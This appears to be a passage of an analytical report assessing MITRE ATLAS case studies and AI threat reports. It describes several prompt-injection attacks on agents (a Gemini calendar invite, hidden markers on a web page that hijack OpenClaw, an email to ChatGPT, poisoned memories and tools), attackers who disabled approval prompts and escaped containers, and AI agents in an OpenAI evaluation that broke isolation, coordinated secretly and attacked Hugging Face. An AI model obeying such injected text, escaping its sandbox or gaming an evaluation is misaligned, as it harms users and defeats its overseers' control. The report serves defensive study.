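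Attacks on agents can also require less preparation. The Azure team had to steal a model and its data before preparing its inputs. In 2025 researchers at the security company SafeBreach only needed to send a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in the title. Gemini, Google's assistant, read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and a later reply from the user as simple as "Thanks" could trigger the instructions. The researchers used this method to delete calendar events, retrieve email data and control connected devices such as lights and windows.

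These cases suggest that attacks take less effort than they used to, but MITRE doesn't record how many hours or failed attempts went into either exercise. The SafeBreach team may have spent weeks finding instructions that worked, but once someone has found them, sending another invitation takes almost no effort.

The other half of the 2023 argument, that ordinary measures are often better than a more robust model, still holds for agents. In April 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that instructions planted in a software project could make Anthropic's coding agent reveal a secret key. They showed this in a laboratory copy of the kind of automated process developers use. Anthropic fixed the problem six days later by blocking the agent from reading certain sensitive files, which required no change to the model.

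Another coding tool, Cursor, asks for the user's approval before it runs a command. MITRE says this could stop an attack that uses text on a web page to get the agent to steal passwords and keys, if the user reads the request and refuses.

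## Real incidents in ATLAS

The other 18 case studies in the July 2026 release are incidents. Ten date from 2024 or later, so ATLAS's record of real attacks is newer than its first 30 case studies suggest. But MITRE uses "incident" for quite different things. This table sorts the 18 by what their summaries in MITRE's data file describe.

| What the summary documents | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
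| An attack that reached an unwilling victim | 11 | Tay, the Chinese tax fraud, ID.me, PyTorch, ShadowRay, LLM Jacking, the copying of Claude, SesameOp and LAMEHUG (spying malware), Postmark (a fake email tool for AI agents), Storm-2139 (a group that used stolen accounts to make illicit images) |
| Malicious material or a failed attempt, with no successful attack described | 5 | Infected models on Hugging Face, altered phishing pages, ProKYC (a deepfake tool on sale to criminals), malware with a prompt injection, Amazon Q |
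| Suspicious activity with no known motive | 1 | VirusTotal |
| Access by researchers | 1 | Clearview AI |

By this rough count, 11 of the 68 case studies (16%) describe a successful attack on a victim who had not consented to it. In two of those, AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target. LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands for the machines it had infected, and SesameOp's operators sent their commands through an OpenAI service.

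The Amazon Q case is a good reason to read a case study's summary as well as its steps. In July 2025 someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to an extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the extension, but said that a syntax error stopped the code from running. MITRE reports this in the summary, but the last step describes the agent deleting them, so a program that reads only the steps would count the deletion as having happened.

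The next table covers five cases in more detail. The last one, MITRE's investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw, combines four case studies.

| Case | Attacker | Did the victim confirm it? | Recorded harm | Sources MITRE cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | "4chan Users" | Yes, Microsoft | Abusive posts and the loss of the product | Microsoft's statement, a magazine article, two public databases |
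| Chinese tax fraud (from 2018) | Two individuals | No statement cited | $77 million | One newspaper article |
| PyTorch (2022) | Unknown | Yes, the PyTorch project | Data exposed on an unstated number of machines | PyTorch's statement, one news analysis |
| ShadowRay (from 2023) | Unknown | No victim named | Cryptocurrency mining on victims' machines | Two security companies, the software's maintainer, a vulnerability database |
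| OpenClaw (2026) | Researchers | No malicious attack to confirm | None from malicious use | Mainly the researchers' own accounts |

### Tay and the tax office

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot learned from its conversations, and users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages. They also used a "repeat after me" command that made Tay say whatever they typed. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours and apologized.

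The evidence that Tay's training data was poisoned is that the chatbot later used the same kind of language as the attackers, unprompted, with people who had nothing to do with the attack. Repeating a phrase on command doesn't show that a model has learned anything. MITRE records four steps, all concerning the model or its data. The attackers didn't need to break into any system, because anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay.

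The sources for the Tay case would meet ATT&CK's standards. Microsoft, the victim, published its own account, and MITRE also cites a magazine article. The two databases MITRE cites catalogue AI failures, so they probably add little independent evidence. The attribution to 4chan is weaker, since MITRE doesn't state which source it comes from. The case would still not belong in ATT&CK, which covers intrusions into computer networks.

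The tax fraud has much larger losses and weaker sources. MITRE tells it in eight steps:

1. Two people bought identity details and high-definition photos of faces on an online black market.
2. They registered accounts in the tax system under those identities.
3. They bought cheap, customized phones.
4. They installed modified Android software and a virtual camera, an app that lets a phone pass off a recording as live video.
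5. They got software that animated the photos, with effects such as blinking.
6. They played the resulting video to the face-recognition service.
7. The service accepted it.
8. They used their access to send invoices to supposed clients of a shell company.

Steps 5 to 7 are specific to face recognition, and the rest are ordinary fraud. Blocking any of several ordinary steps might have stopped the fraud, for example by making it harder to register an account in someone else's name.

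MITRE's only reference is an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. MITRE credits a team at Ant Group with reporting the case but doesn't link to anything the team wrote, so a reader can't tell who supplied the detail about blinking. It also cites no statement from the tax office or a court. An ATT&CK analyst could use a newspaper article, but would have to tie each step to a source. The case also has the same problem of scope as Tay, and MITRE has a separate catalogue for such crimes, the Fight Fraud Framework.

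The smaller ID.me fraud has better evidence. MITRE cites two announcements by American prosecutors, one about the indictment and one about the sentence of six years and nine months. The case is probably the best place to start for an example of criminals beating face recognition.

### PyTorch and ShadowRay

PyTorch publishes a nightly build, an early version with the latest changes. In December 2022, this build depended on torchtriton, a package that PyTorch supplied itself. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The installer gave PyPI priority over other sources, so people who used it to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

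The package collected the machine's account list, environment variables, login keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory. It sent them out through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers normally use to find internet addresses. PyTorch announced the attack on 30 December, removed the dependency and renamed it.

MITRE lists three steps: poisoning the package, collecting data and exfiltrating it. None depends on AI, and the same method could work on a package for accounting software. The case is in ATLAS because the target was an AI library.

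This case would easily pass ATT&CK's source criteria. The organization responsible for the software described what happened, and the record is specific enough for another company to search its logs. The second source is a news analysis, which may rely on PyTorch's statement for some of its facts. We don't know who did it or why. Copying people's login keys goes well beyond what a tester might do to prove that the package had run.

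ShadowRay is harder to judge. Ray's Jobs API, an interface for sending work to a cluster, lets users run any code without logging in. Researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, the missing login check, because it considers this a design decision and expects customers to run Ray on a protected network. Security scanners didn't flag the flaw while it was in dispute, so Oligo called it a "shadow vulnerability".

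The case study has seven steps, but only two describe traces of an attacker:

| Step | What MITRE writes |
|---|---|
| Find exposed clusters | Attackers "can" scan for them |
| Run code through the Jobs API | Attackers "could" do this |
| Collect models and data | Attackers "could" do this; researchers saw companies' work running |
| Collect passwords and keys | Attackers "could" do this; researchers saw the keys |
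| Remove data | Researchers found reverse shells, connections that let an outsider control a machine |
| Replace a victim's models | Stolen tokens "could allow" this |
| Cause financial harm | Researchers found cryptocurrency miners |

Even the reverse shells show only that someone controlled the machines, not that any data left them. Oligo's estimate of nearly $1 billion is the value of the compromised machines, not the amount of money lost.

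ATT&CK's rule against filling gaps would shorten this record considerably. An analyst could list the mining and the reverse shells, and Oligo's finding that attackers had exploited the clusters would support an entry for Exploit Public-Facing Application. The analyst would have to leave out the theft of models and the planting of altered ones, the step most specific to AI. MITRE cites a second security company, Protect AI, but doesn't say in the record whether Protect AI's staff examined any machines themselves.

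The cases that come closest to ATT&CK's standard are the ones where AI matters least. PyTorch and ShadowRay were familiar kinds of intrusion against people who happened to be doing AI work. Tay and the tax fraud depended on weaknesses in AI, but neither required breaking into a network. The four cases offer little help to a defender worried mainly about a break-in aimed at a model.

### The OpenClaw report

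OpenClaw quickly became popular in early 2026, and researchers soon began to attack it. On 9 February MITRE (2026) published an investigation of what it called "critical incidents", covering four cases from the previous 16 days. This is almost certainly the document that Cunningham and Dotter later called the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report.

**Exposed control panels (25 January).** Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find hundreds of OpenClaw control panels. Some had no login, and a badly configured proxy let him get past the login on others. He found keys for Anthropic, Telegram and Slack accounts in the configuration files. He also got the agent to run commands, in at least one case with full administrator rights inside its container, the closed-off environment where it ran.

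**A poisoned skill (26 January).** O'Reilly's add-on, which warned the people who installed it, was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour, according to MITRE's report. MITRE's case study says that O'Reilly used a script to raise the number of downloads, and that 16 users ran the skill in eight hours. The larger number shows how easily he could fake popularity and doesn't measure how many people were at risk.

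**One click (1 February).** The security company DepthFirst built a web page that could take over an OpenClaw user's computer when they followed a link to it. A script on the page opened OpenClaw's control panel with the connection address set to DepthFirst's server. The panel trusted the address and sent its access token there. The script used the token to log in, switched off the setting that requires user approval, moved the agent out of its container and ran commands directly on the computer.

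**Remote control (3 February).** Researchers at HiddenLayer, another security company, put a prompt on a web page and surrounded it with the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate a tool's output from the user's messages. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent mistook part of the text for a request from the user and ran a script that added instructions to a file OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. After that, even a greeting like "Hello" made the agent fetch a list of tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out.

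These are serious weaknesses, and MITRE was right to move fast. Six days after the last attack, defenders had a description of all four, with suggested countermeasures for many of the techniques. For three techniques, including the one for changing an agent's configuration, the countermeasure was "Still Under Investigation".

But nobody in the four cases was a malicious attacker, and ATLAS classifies all four as exercises. The report's details reflect this, mentioning researchers, a "proof-of-concept" and an "exercise". Its headline language, however, calls the cases incidents and presents the analysis as a way to find the techniques that "adversaries rely on".

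Others then repeated the stronger version. Sundar (2026) announced the report as an analysis of "OpenClaw incidents" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, refers to "four confirmed attack cases". That phrase is accurate if a test counts as an attack, but many readers will assume there were victims.

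The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title is harder to defend. MITRE looked for the techniques that appeared most often across the cases, among them prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration. It also treats the maturity of an attack as a proxy for how likely it is in the real world. O'Reilly was behind two of the cases, so the frequencies reflect the choices of one person and two companies and can't show what criminals are likely to do. Counting techniques is still a sensible way to find weak points in OpenClaw, because closing a step that several attacks share would block all of them.

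None of the four cases could become a procedure in ATT&CK, but MITRE could use them to justify new techniques. The sources are good enough to show that the attacks work, although the evidence for each attack comes mainly from the people who carried it out. The one-click flaw also has an entry in a public vulnerability database.

Real attackers do seem to have misused OpenClaw at about the same time. Conscia, a security services vendor, describes a campaign called ClawHavoc that put 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry, 12% of the total, mostly to install the malware Atomic macOS Stealer. The July 2026 release of ATLAS has no case study of ClawHavoc, although it documents the demonstration with 16 users in detail. If Conscia's account is right, ClawHavoc was the kind of crime that the demonstration was meant to warn about.

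### One kind of discovery, two types

The Clearview AI case is much like that of O'Reilly's exposed control panels. Researchers at spiderSilk got into a code server that held credentials for cloud storage with about 70,000 video samples, copies of Clearview's apps and access tokens for its Slack workspace.

| | Clearview AI (2020) | OpenClaw control panels (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Researchers at spiderSilk | Jamieson O'Reilly |
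| Weakness | Server open to anyone who registered | Panels with no login, or one he could bypass |
| What they reached | Credentials, video samples, apps | Credentials, system prompt, command line |
| Recorded consent of the owner | None | None |
| Malicious use documented | No | No |
| Type in ATLAS | Incident | Exercise |

MITRE gives no reason for the difference. The reason may be that Clearview's data was actually exposed, which many companies would call a security incident, but so were the OpenClaw users' keys that O'Reilly could read. It would be more consistent to classify both cases as exercises, or to add a third type for exposures that researchers find first.

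The choice may affect the maturity labels. The researchers carried out the first two of the four steps in the Clearview record, registering an account and collecting data. In the third, adversaries "could have downloaded training data", and in the fourth, future versions of the app "could have been compromised".

MITRE maps the third step to Acquire Public AI Artifacts, a technique it labels Realized. MITRE doesn't publish which case it based that label on, so incidents other than Clearview may also support it. If Clearview is the only one, the label depends on a sentence describing something nobody is known to have done.

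The sources for the Clearview case would meet ATT&CK's standard, because MITRE cites articles by three news organizations. But an ATT&CK procedure also needs an attacker, and the Clearview record doesn't have one. Without Clearview, ATLAS has 17 incidents.

### Do demonstrations predict attacks?

If attackers regularly adopt what researchers publish, an exercise is an early warning, and defenders could use the usual delay between exercise and attack to plan. ATLAS has dates for both exercises and incidents, so we can roughly test whether this happens. The table pairs exercises with incidents that used a similar method. There are only seven pairs, and choosing them takes some judgement.

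| Method | Exercise | Real use or attempt | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a commercial model by training on its answers | Translation services, April 2020 | Claude, reported February 2026 | Exercise, by 5 years 10 months |
| Altering an input by hand to fool a classifier | Cylance, July 2019 | Phishing pages, December 2022 | Exercise, by 3 years 5 months |
| Hiding instructions in something a model will read | ChatGPT, May 2023 | Malware prototype, June 2025 | Exercise, by 2 years 1 month |
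| Putting malware in a shared AI model | Hugging Face, August 2023 | Hugging Face, February 2025 | Exercise, by 1 year 6 months |
| Poisoning a tool for AI agents | Invariant Labs, April 2025 | Postmark, September 2025 | Exercise, by 5 months |
| Playing fake video to a face-recognition check | iProov, 2024 | Chinese tax office, from 2018 | Real use, by about 6 years |
| Controlling malware through an AI service | Check Point, February 2026 | SesameOp, July 2025 | Real use, by 7 months |

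The exercise came first in five pairs, but the gaps range from five months to almost six years, which is too wide a range for a defender to plan around. Some of the dates are when a report was published rather than when the attack happened, so the true gaps may be shorter.

Only two of the five are close matches. The companies that copied Claude used about 16 million queries to do broadly what the Berkeley researchers had done to translation services. The criminals who put malware into models on Hugging Face did much the same as a researcher had there a year and a half earlier, but they also damaged the files so that the malware ran before loading failed, which kept the site's scanner from detecting it.

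The Postmark case is a looser match. The security company Invariant Labs had put hidden instructions to the AI agent in a tool's description, so that the agent would hand over passwords and keys. The Postmark attacker published a working email tool under Postmark's name, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that blind-copied every email to their own address. That takes a small change to ordinary code and no knowledge of language models. Invariant Labs had correctly identified agent tools as a target, but a defender who only scanned tool descriptions for suspicious prompts would have missed the attack.

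#### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection matters most because so many of the recent exercises depend on it. The malware prototype that Check Point found is the only incident close to a real attack of this kind. However, its message to AI analysis tools didn't work in Check Point's tests, and the malware was unfinished.

MITRE maps this step to direct prompt injection, which looks like a mistake because the attacker had no access to the chat and hid the message in a file for the model to read. MITRE made the opposite error with O'Reilly's work on the exposed panels, recording his prompts as indirect although he typed them straight into the chat. Correcting the malware record could change the label for indirect injection from Demonstrated to Realized on the basis of one failed attempt.

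Amazon Q, the other incident with a prompt injection, is also a doubtful example of one. The attacker had already changed the extension's code and used it to launch an agent with their own prompt, so they didn't need to trick the agent into treating outside text as instructions.

ATLAS has no record of a successful indirect prompt injection by a real attacker, more than three years after the ChatGPT exercise. Criminals may have easier methods, or victims may not notice the attacks, since an assistant that leaks an email may leave no trace that its user would recognize.

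#### Poisoned packages

For poisoned packages, whether an exercise came before the real attack depends on how broadly we define the technique. MITRE maps the PyTorch attack to the same sub-technique as an exercise from July 2022, five months earlier. But the PyTorch attack used two packages with the same name, while the exercise showed that a shared notebook on Google Colab, a service for running code online, could contain malicious code. These methods have little in common, so we can't conclude anything from the five-month gap.

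A narrower method is to register a package name that chatbots tend to invent. In an exercise that MITRE dates to June 2024, researchers found that ChatGPT recommended a package that didn't exist. They uploaded an empty package under that name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads. Attackers had already poisoned a package for AI developers before this exercise, but none of the 18 incidents used a name invented by a chatbot, which was the new part of the method.

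#### What seven pairs can't show

Of the 50 exercises, 22 date from 2025 or 2026. Even the oldest of these had been public for only about a year and a half by the July 2026 release. Three of the five gaps in the table are longer than that, so it is too early to call these exercises failed predictions.

To test whether demonstrations predict attacks, we would also need to know, for comparison, how often attackers use methods that nobody has demonstrated. We can't get that figure from ATLAS, because an undemonstrated method normally enters the catalogue only after someone has used it. Even when an exercise came before an attack, the record doesn't show that the attacker had heard of it.

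Three attack methods that researchers have demonstrated have no real counterpart among the 18 incidents. MITRE's exercises with misleading inputs found by an algorithm go back to 2019. Those with hidden triggers go back to January 2021, when researchers showed that they could plant such triggers in 54 Android apps. The third method, the Morris II worm, dates from March 2024.

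## Threat reports on AI in 2025 and 2026

MITRE could build ATT&CK because security companies kept publishing accounts of intrusions. Similar reports about AI now appear regularly, but most cover attackers who use AI as a tool against ordinary networks. ATLAS most needs reports of real attacks on AI systems, and these are still scarce.

Recent reports fall into three kinds:

| Kind | Target | Who directs the attack | Example |
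|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with AI | Ordinary networks | People, with AI doing part of the work | The spying campaign GTG-1002 |
| Attacks by AI agents during tests | Systems outside the test | No human attacker | The Hugging Face incident |
| Attacks on AI | Models, agents and the services around them | People | Storm-2139 |

Only attacks on AI systems fall fully within ATLAS's scope. The victim of an attack carried out with AI may not use AI itself, and its defenders see scans, stolen passwords and copied files, which ATT&CK already covers. An AI agent that breaks out of a test doesn't fully fit ATLAS either, because ATLAS describes what attackers do to AI systems rather than what those systems do to others.

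MITRE doesn't apply this boundary strictly. ATLAS has case studies of SesameOp and LAMEHUG, in which attackers used AI as a tool. MITRE links the LAMEHUG case to ATT&CK's record of APT28, the group behind it.

### Attackers who use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE dates the campaign to September 2025 and describes the group as probably linked to China. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to VentureBeat, the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations on its own.

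ATT&CK's record of GTG-1002's campaign has 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Only two are specifically about AI: obtaining access to an AI tool, and generating content with it. The rest, such as looking for user accounts and exploiting a public-facing application, were already familiar to defenders who knew ATT&CK.

All 26 entries cite the same source, evidently Anthropic's report. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but an AI company doesn't normally have the victims' logs. MITRE names no victim and doesn't record how many of the 30 organizations the attackers got into. Outsiders would also find it hard to check what share of the work Claude did. By the standards MITRE's analysts apply to sources, the account is detailed but has little corroboration.

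#### The Mexican government breach

The evidence is broader for a campaign against the Mexican government. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government agencies, according to TechRadar's summary of an investigation by the security company Gambit. At the federal tax authority alone, the attacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records. VentureBeat refers to 195 million taxpayers, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure must be a count of records.

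Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* explains that Gambit discovered the attack because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. This lucky find let people outside both the AI company and the victims' organizations read what the attacker had asked for. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's claim that the attacker used Claude.

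Other security companies have examined parts of the campaign. Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, analysed 350 files and other traces from a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) says most were malicious scripts written by AI. OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* reports that the attackers tried to move from ordinary computers to industrial control systems but failed.

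Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, tracks related activity under the label CL-CRI-1131. It lists server certificates from February, April and June 2026, and mentions a report by another company, CloudSEK, on activity in June, so the attackers may have continued after the period Gambit described.

TechRadar describes a single attacker, while OODA Loop describes a small band. Expert Insights reports that AI-assisted work produced about 75% of the remote commands. Comparing this with the 80 to 90% in the GTG-1002 case can't show which campaign was more autonomous, because the GTG-1002 figure is a share of tactical operations, not commands. One human decision, such as which agency to attack, may also matter more than a thousand commands run by an agent.

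#### How ATT&CK has absorbed these attacks

ATT&CK's existing system can clearly handle threat reports on AI. MITRE added the GTG-1002 campaign in version 19, in April 2026, and the Mexican breach in version 20, in October. Each entry appeared seven or eight months after the attack, compared with 17 months for the Ukrainian power cut.

SCYTHE, a company that sells security testing software, lists four new campaigns in ATT&CK version 19, and the total rose by two more in version 20. Attackers used AI in at least two of these six. That share is not a reliable estimate of how often intrusions involve AI, because analysts and security companies have good reason to choose novel cases.

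Version 19 of ATT&CK introduced Query Public AI Services, which covers using public language models to research targets and plan attacks, and Generate Content, which covers producing text, images or sound. For version 20, MITRE announced further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the Enterprise matrix. These are a small part of the matrix, which grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques between the two versions, to a total of 706.

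The evidence for a technique can be narrower than its name suggests. Hermes Codex, a website that analysed version 19, presents Generate Content as a way to write convincing phishing messages. In the GTG-1002 record, the attackers used Claude to document their operation, including the services and passwords they had found. This is evidence for the technique, but not for AI-written phishing. As with ATLAS's maturity labels, readers have to check which version of the behaviour someone observed.

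#### What an AI company can see

Anthropic has also published data on many smaller cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of malicious activity to ATT&CK. They shared some results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. According to AESOP Academy (2026), they analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. In 67.3% of the cases (about 560), the user asked AI to write malware or otherwise help prepare an attack.

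Threat reports from AI companies could help fill ATT&CK's gap on how attackers plan, because a company can see some of the planning when an attacker asks the company's model for help. At least nine of the 26 entries for GTG-1002 belong to the two planning tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development.

The 832 banned accounts are not a count of intrusions, because one person can have several accounts and someone who asks for malware may never use it. The data also leave out attackers who used other companies' models or whom Anthropic didn't catch. Most of these cases appear only in percentages, without individual descriptions that readers could compare with a victim's evidence.

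The trends need similar caution. The share of medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% to 56% over the year, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% and searches for accounts inside victims' systems rose by 8.9%. These changes may reflect more ambitious attackers or improvements in Anthropic's ability to spot dangerous ones.

Guru and colleagues also question whether an attacker's technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use is still a good guide to the risk they pose. If AI lets a beginner use many techniques, a long list in ATT&CK no longer suggests a skilled group. Groups may also become harder to recognize by their habits if many of them use the same model to choose their methods.

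Anthropic isn't the only source of these reports. VentureBeat cites a Bloomberg report on Russian-speaking hackers who used commercial AI tools to break into over 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks. Published reports on attacks that use AI are accumulating much as reports on ordinary intrusions did, and many of the attacks they describe are themselves ordinary intrusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

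In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where people share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated agents that were supposed to be isolated while taking an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

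The public evidence is unusually good. The victim disclosed the attack before anyone had identified the attacker, and the agents' developer and an outside investigator both published accounts within about six weeks. The investigators could also study the agents' messages to one another, whereas after an ordinary intrusion they usually have to infer the attacker's aims from the traces that remain.

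The incident shows that AI agents can attack an unwilling organization without a person directing them. It is much weaker evidence of which methods criminals would choose, because the agents were responding to the goals and conditions of a test, and a criminal would have no interest in how OpenAI scores its models.

The attack doesn't fit either type of ATLAS case study, incident or exercise. It began in a test, but the victim had not agreed to take part, and no researcher had chosen to attack it. MITRE could map the attack's steps to ATT&CK techniques, but would still have to decide whom to name as the attacker.

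The July 2026 release of ATLAS has no record of the Hugging Face incident, GTG-1002 or the Mexican breach. It isn't surprising that Hugging Face is missing, since the latest changes in that release date from 31 July, almost four weeks before METR published its findings. GTG-1002, however, had been public for eight months. Leaving it out is consistent with ATLAS's subject, but not with including LAMEHUG.

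### Reports of attacks on AI systems

Eight of the ten ATLAS incidents from 2024 or later are attacks on AI systems or their users. The table, based on MITRE's summaries, shows who reported each one and what the attackers are known to have achieved.

| Case | Reported by | Recorded result | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Jacking, May 2024 | Sysdig | Use of language models on other people's cloud accounts | Unnamed account holders |
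| ProKYC, October 2024 | Cato Networks | A tool on sale for defeating identity checks | None described |
| Storm-2139, December 2024 | Microsoft | Use of stolen accounts to make illicit images | Microsoft and its customers |
| Infected models on Hugging Face, February 2025 | ReversingLabs | Malicious files available to download | None described |
| Malware with a prompt injection, June 2025 | Check Point | No effect on the models tested | None described |
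| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Amazon | Malicious code in a released product, which failed to run | None affected, according to Amazon |
| Postmark, September 2025 | Koi | Copies of users' emails | Users, number not given |
| Copying of Claude, February 2026 | Anthropic | Answers to about 16 million queries | Anthropic |

Only four of the eight involve a successful attack on a victim. The other four show that someone made or distributed something malicious, which is evidence of intent but not of harm. MITRE's OpenClaw report doesn't add to the total, because researchers carried out all four attacks it describes.

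In three of the four successful cases, the attackers wanted to use or copy a language model. In the fourth, the Postmark attacker wanted people's email. Four cases are too few to establish what criminals prefer, but they show that access to an expensive model can itself be worth stealing.

The quality of the evidence varies. Sysdig based its technical analysis of LLM Jacking on Amazon's cloud logs, which show what happened on the affected accounts, but its figure of up to $46,000 a day is a worst-case estimate, not a recorded loss. Microsoft sued over Storm-2139, so the accused can dispute the evidence in court. For the copying of Claude, MITRE cites only Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses.

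Five of the eight reports came from security companies and three from companies whose services or products the attackers had targeted. Conditions were similar in ATT&CK's early years, except that AI and cloud companies are more often both victim and investigator. Companies that investigate attacks on themselves know their own systems best but also have the most to lose from an embarrassing report.

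Amazon's response is an example of useful disclosure because customers could check which version they had installed, even though the attack had failed. Someone added the malicious code on 13 July 2025, and Amazon released it on 17 July, acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had replaced the release by 25 July. Amazon also published a security bulletin, and the flaw was listed in a public vulnerability database.

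### Why attacks on AI are hard to document

Ordinary intrusions already go underreported, and AI adds several problems. In many ordinary attacks, investigators can look for an unfamiliar program or a suspicious login, but an AI assistant that follows hidden instructions uses its own account and normal permissions. If it reads a file and sends an email, the log may look exactly the same as if the user had requested both actions.

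To recognize such an attack, an investigator needs to know what the user asked, what outside text the model read and what the assistant did next. A log of only the assistant's actions is of limited use. Even the full record may not show why the model acted, since harmless and malicious requests can lead to the same action.

Several ATLAS exercises show that a user might notice little of an attack. In ZombieAgent, researchers at the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The user did not have to open the email. ChatGPT read it during an ordinary task and sent private information out through web requests.

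Changes to an assistant's memory can be even harder to investigate. In an attack described on the security blog Embrace the Red, instructions hidden in a shared document made ChatGPT remember false facts in later conversations. MITRE notes that this makes the source of the memories difficult to trace. By the time someone notices a strange answer, they may have forgotten the document or lost access to it.

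Attackers may also be able to tamper with chat records. Lumia Security showed that stolen login tokens gave access to chatbot conversations, and MITRE noted that many desktop apps wouldn't display a prompt the attacker had added to an open chat. The attacker could also change or delete messages. A user's chat history is therefore not enough to rule out an attack.

#### Evidence in separate hands

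The evidence of an attack is often split between companies. An AI provider may have the prompts and answers, while the victim has its own computer logs. In the SesameOp case, Microsoft's investigators found malware on a compromised system. The malware received its commands through an OpenAI service, so someone who had only the traffic to OpenAI might have mistaken it for normal use of AI.

In 2026, Check Point demonstrated a related problem with test malware that communicated through the web services of Grok and Microsoft Copilot, so its traffic went to addresses that many companies trust. Check Point recommended better records of the web requests that AI services make and of how people use the assistants. Without these records, an investigator may not know which provider to ask for help.

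Privacy makes it harder to combine the evidence. Prompts can contain customers' names, business plans or passwords, so a provider can't simply publish them. It can publish a summary, but then outsiders have to trust the provider's interpretation. The Mexican case was unusual because Gambit found the conversations without needing Anthropic to release them.

#### The cost of disclosure

A company that reports a successful attack may lose customers or face lawsuits. If it sells an AI assistant, it may also have to admit that the weakness affects many customers and that it has no complete fix. The company can therefore benefit from keeping quiet even when publishing would help everyone else.

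A short delay in publishing can protect victims. Gambit waited until 10 April 2026 to publish its full report on the Mexican breach, to give the affected organizations more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. That was about eight weeks after the campaign ended. Permanent secrecy, however, leaves other possible victims without a warning.

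Companies also disagree about what counts as a security flaw. In 2025 researchers at Pillar Security showed that hidden text in configuration files could make AI coding assistants write unsafe code. GitHub added a warning about hidden text, but Cursor decided that users were responsible for the risk. If a vendor takes that position, victims may have no official notice to compare with what they have seen.

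### Threat intelligence for AI systems

*Threat intelligence* is information about attackers and their methods that helps organizations defend themselves. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what threat intelligence would need to cover for AI. Defenders have to protect training data, the numerical weights inside a model, and the interfaces people use to access it, as well as computers and networks.

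These parts need different warning signs. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce digital fingerprints for four malicious files in two Hugging Face repositories, and one network address, all from ReversingLabs' investigations. But a fingerprint only helps to find exact copies of a file, since even a tiny change to the file gives it a different fingerprint.

One possible solution is to give similar files similar codes. For example, the codes 10110010 and 10110110 differ in only one of eight positions, so their files may be related. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. A tool could find altered copies of a known malicious model, as well as exact ones, by searching for codes within a certain distance of that model's code.

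This could also produce many false alarms. Developers often make small changes to the same public model, so a harmless model may closely resemble a malicious one. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting several such methods from other fields, but they leave testing AI-specific warning signs in practice to future work.

#### The public databases

Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable sources. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026. But it collects alleged harms and near-harms of every kind, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Most of its records lack optional details such as the attacker's intent, so nobody can reliably count attacks from them.

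The AI Vulnerability Database is closer to a list of technical weaknesses. It contains 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, two of which date from 2025. One of those two involved no attacker. It describes a flaw in a model, which judged the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named.

Collections of malicious prompts can be misleading too. Krawczyk and colleagues mention *Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which compiles other public datasets. Its name doesn't mean that criminals used the prompts against victims. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name. That is more than seven times the number of case studies in ATLAS itself, and such a large number can make the record of real attacks look much fuller than it is.

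#### Private sharing and government exercises

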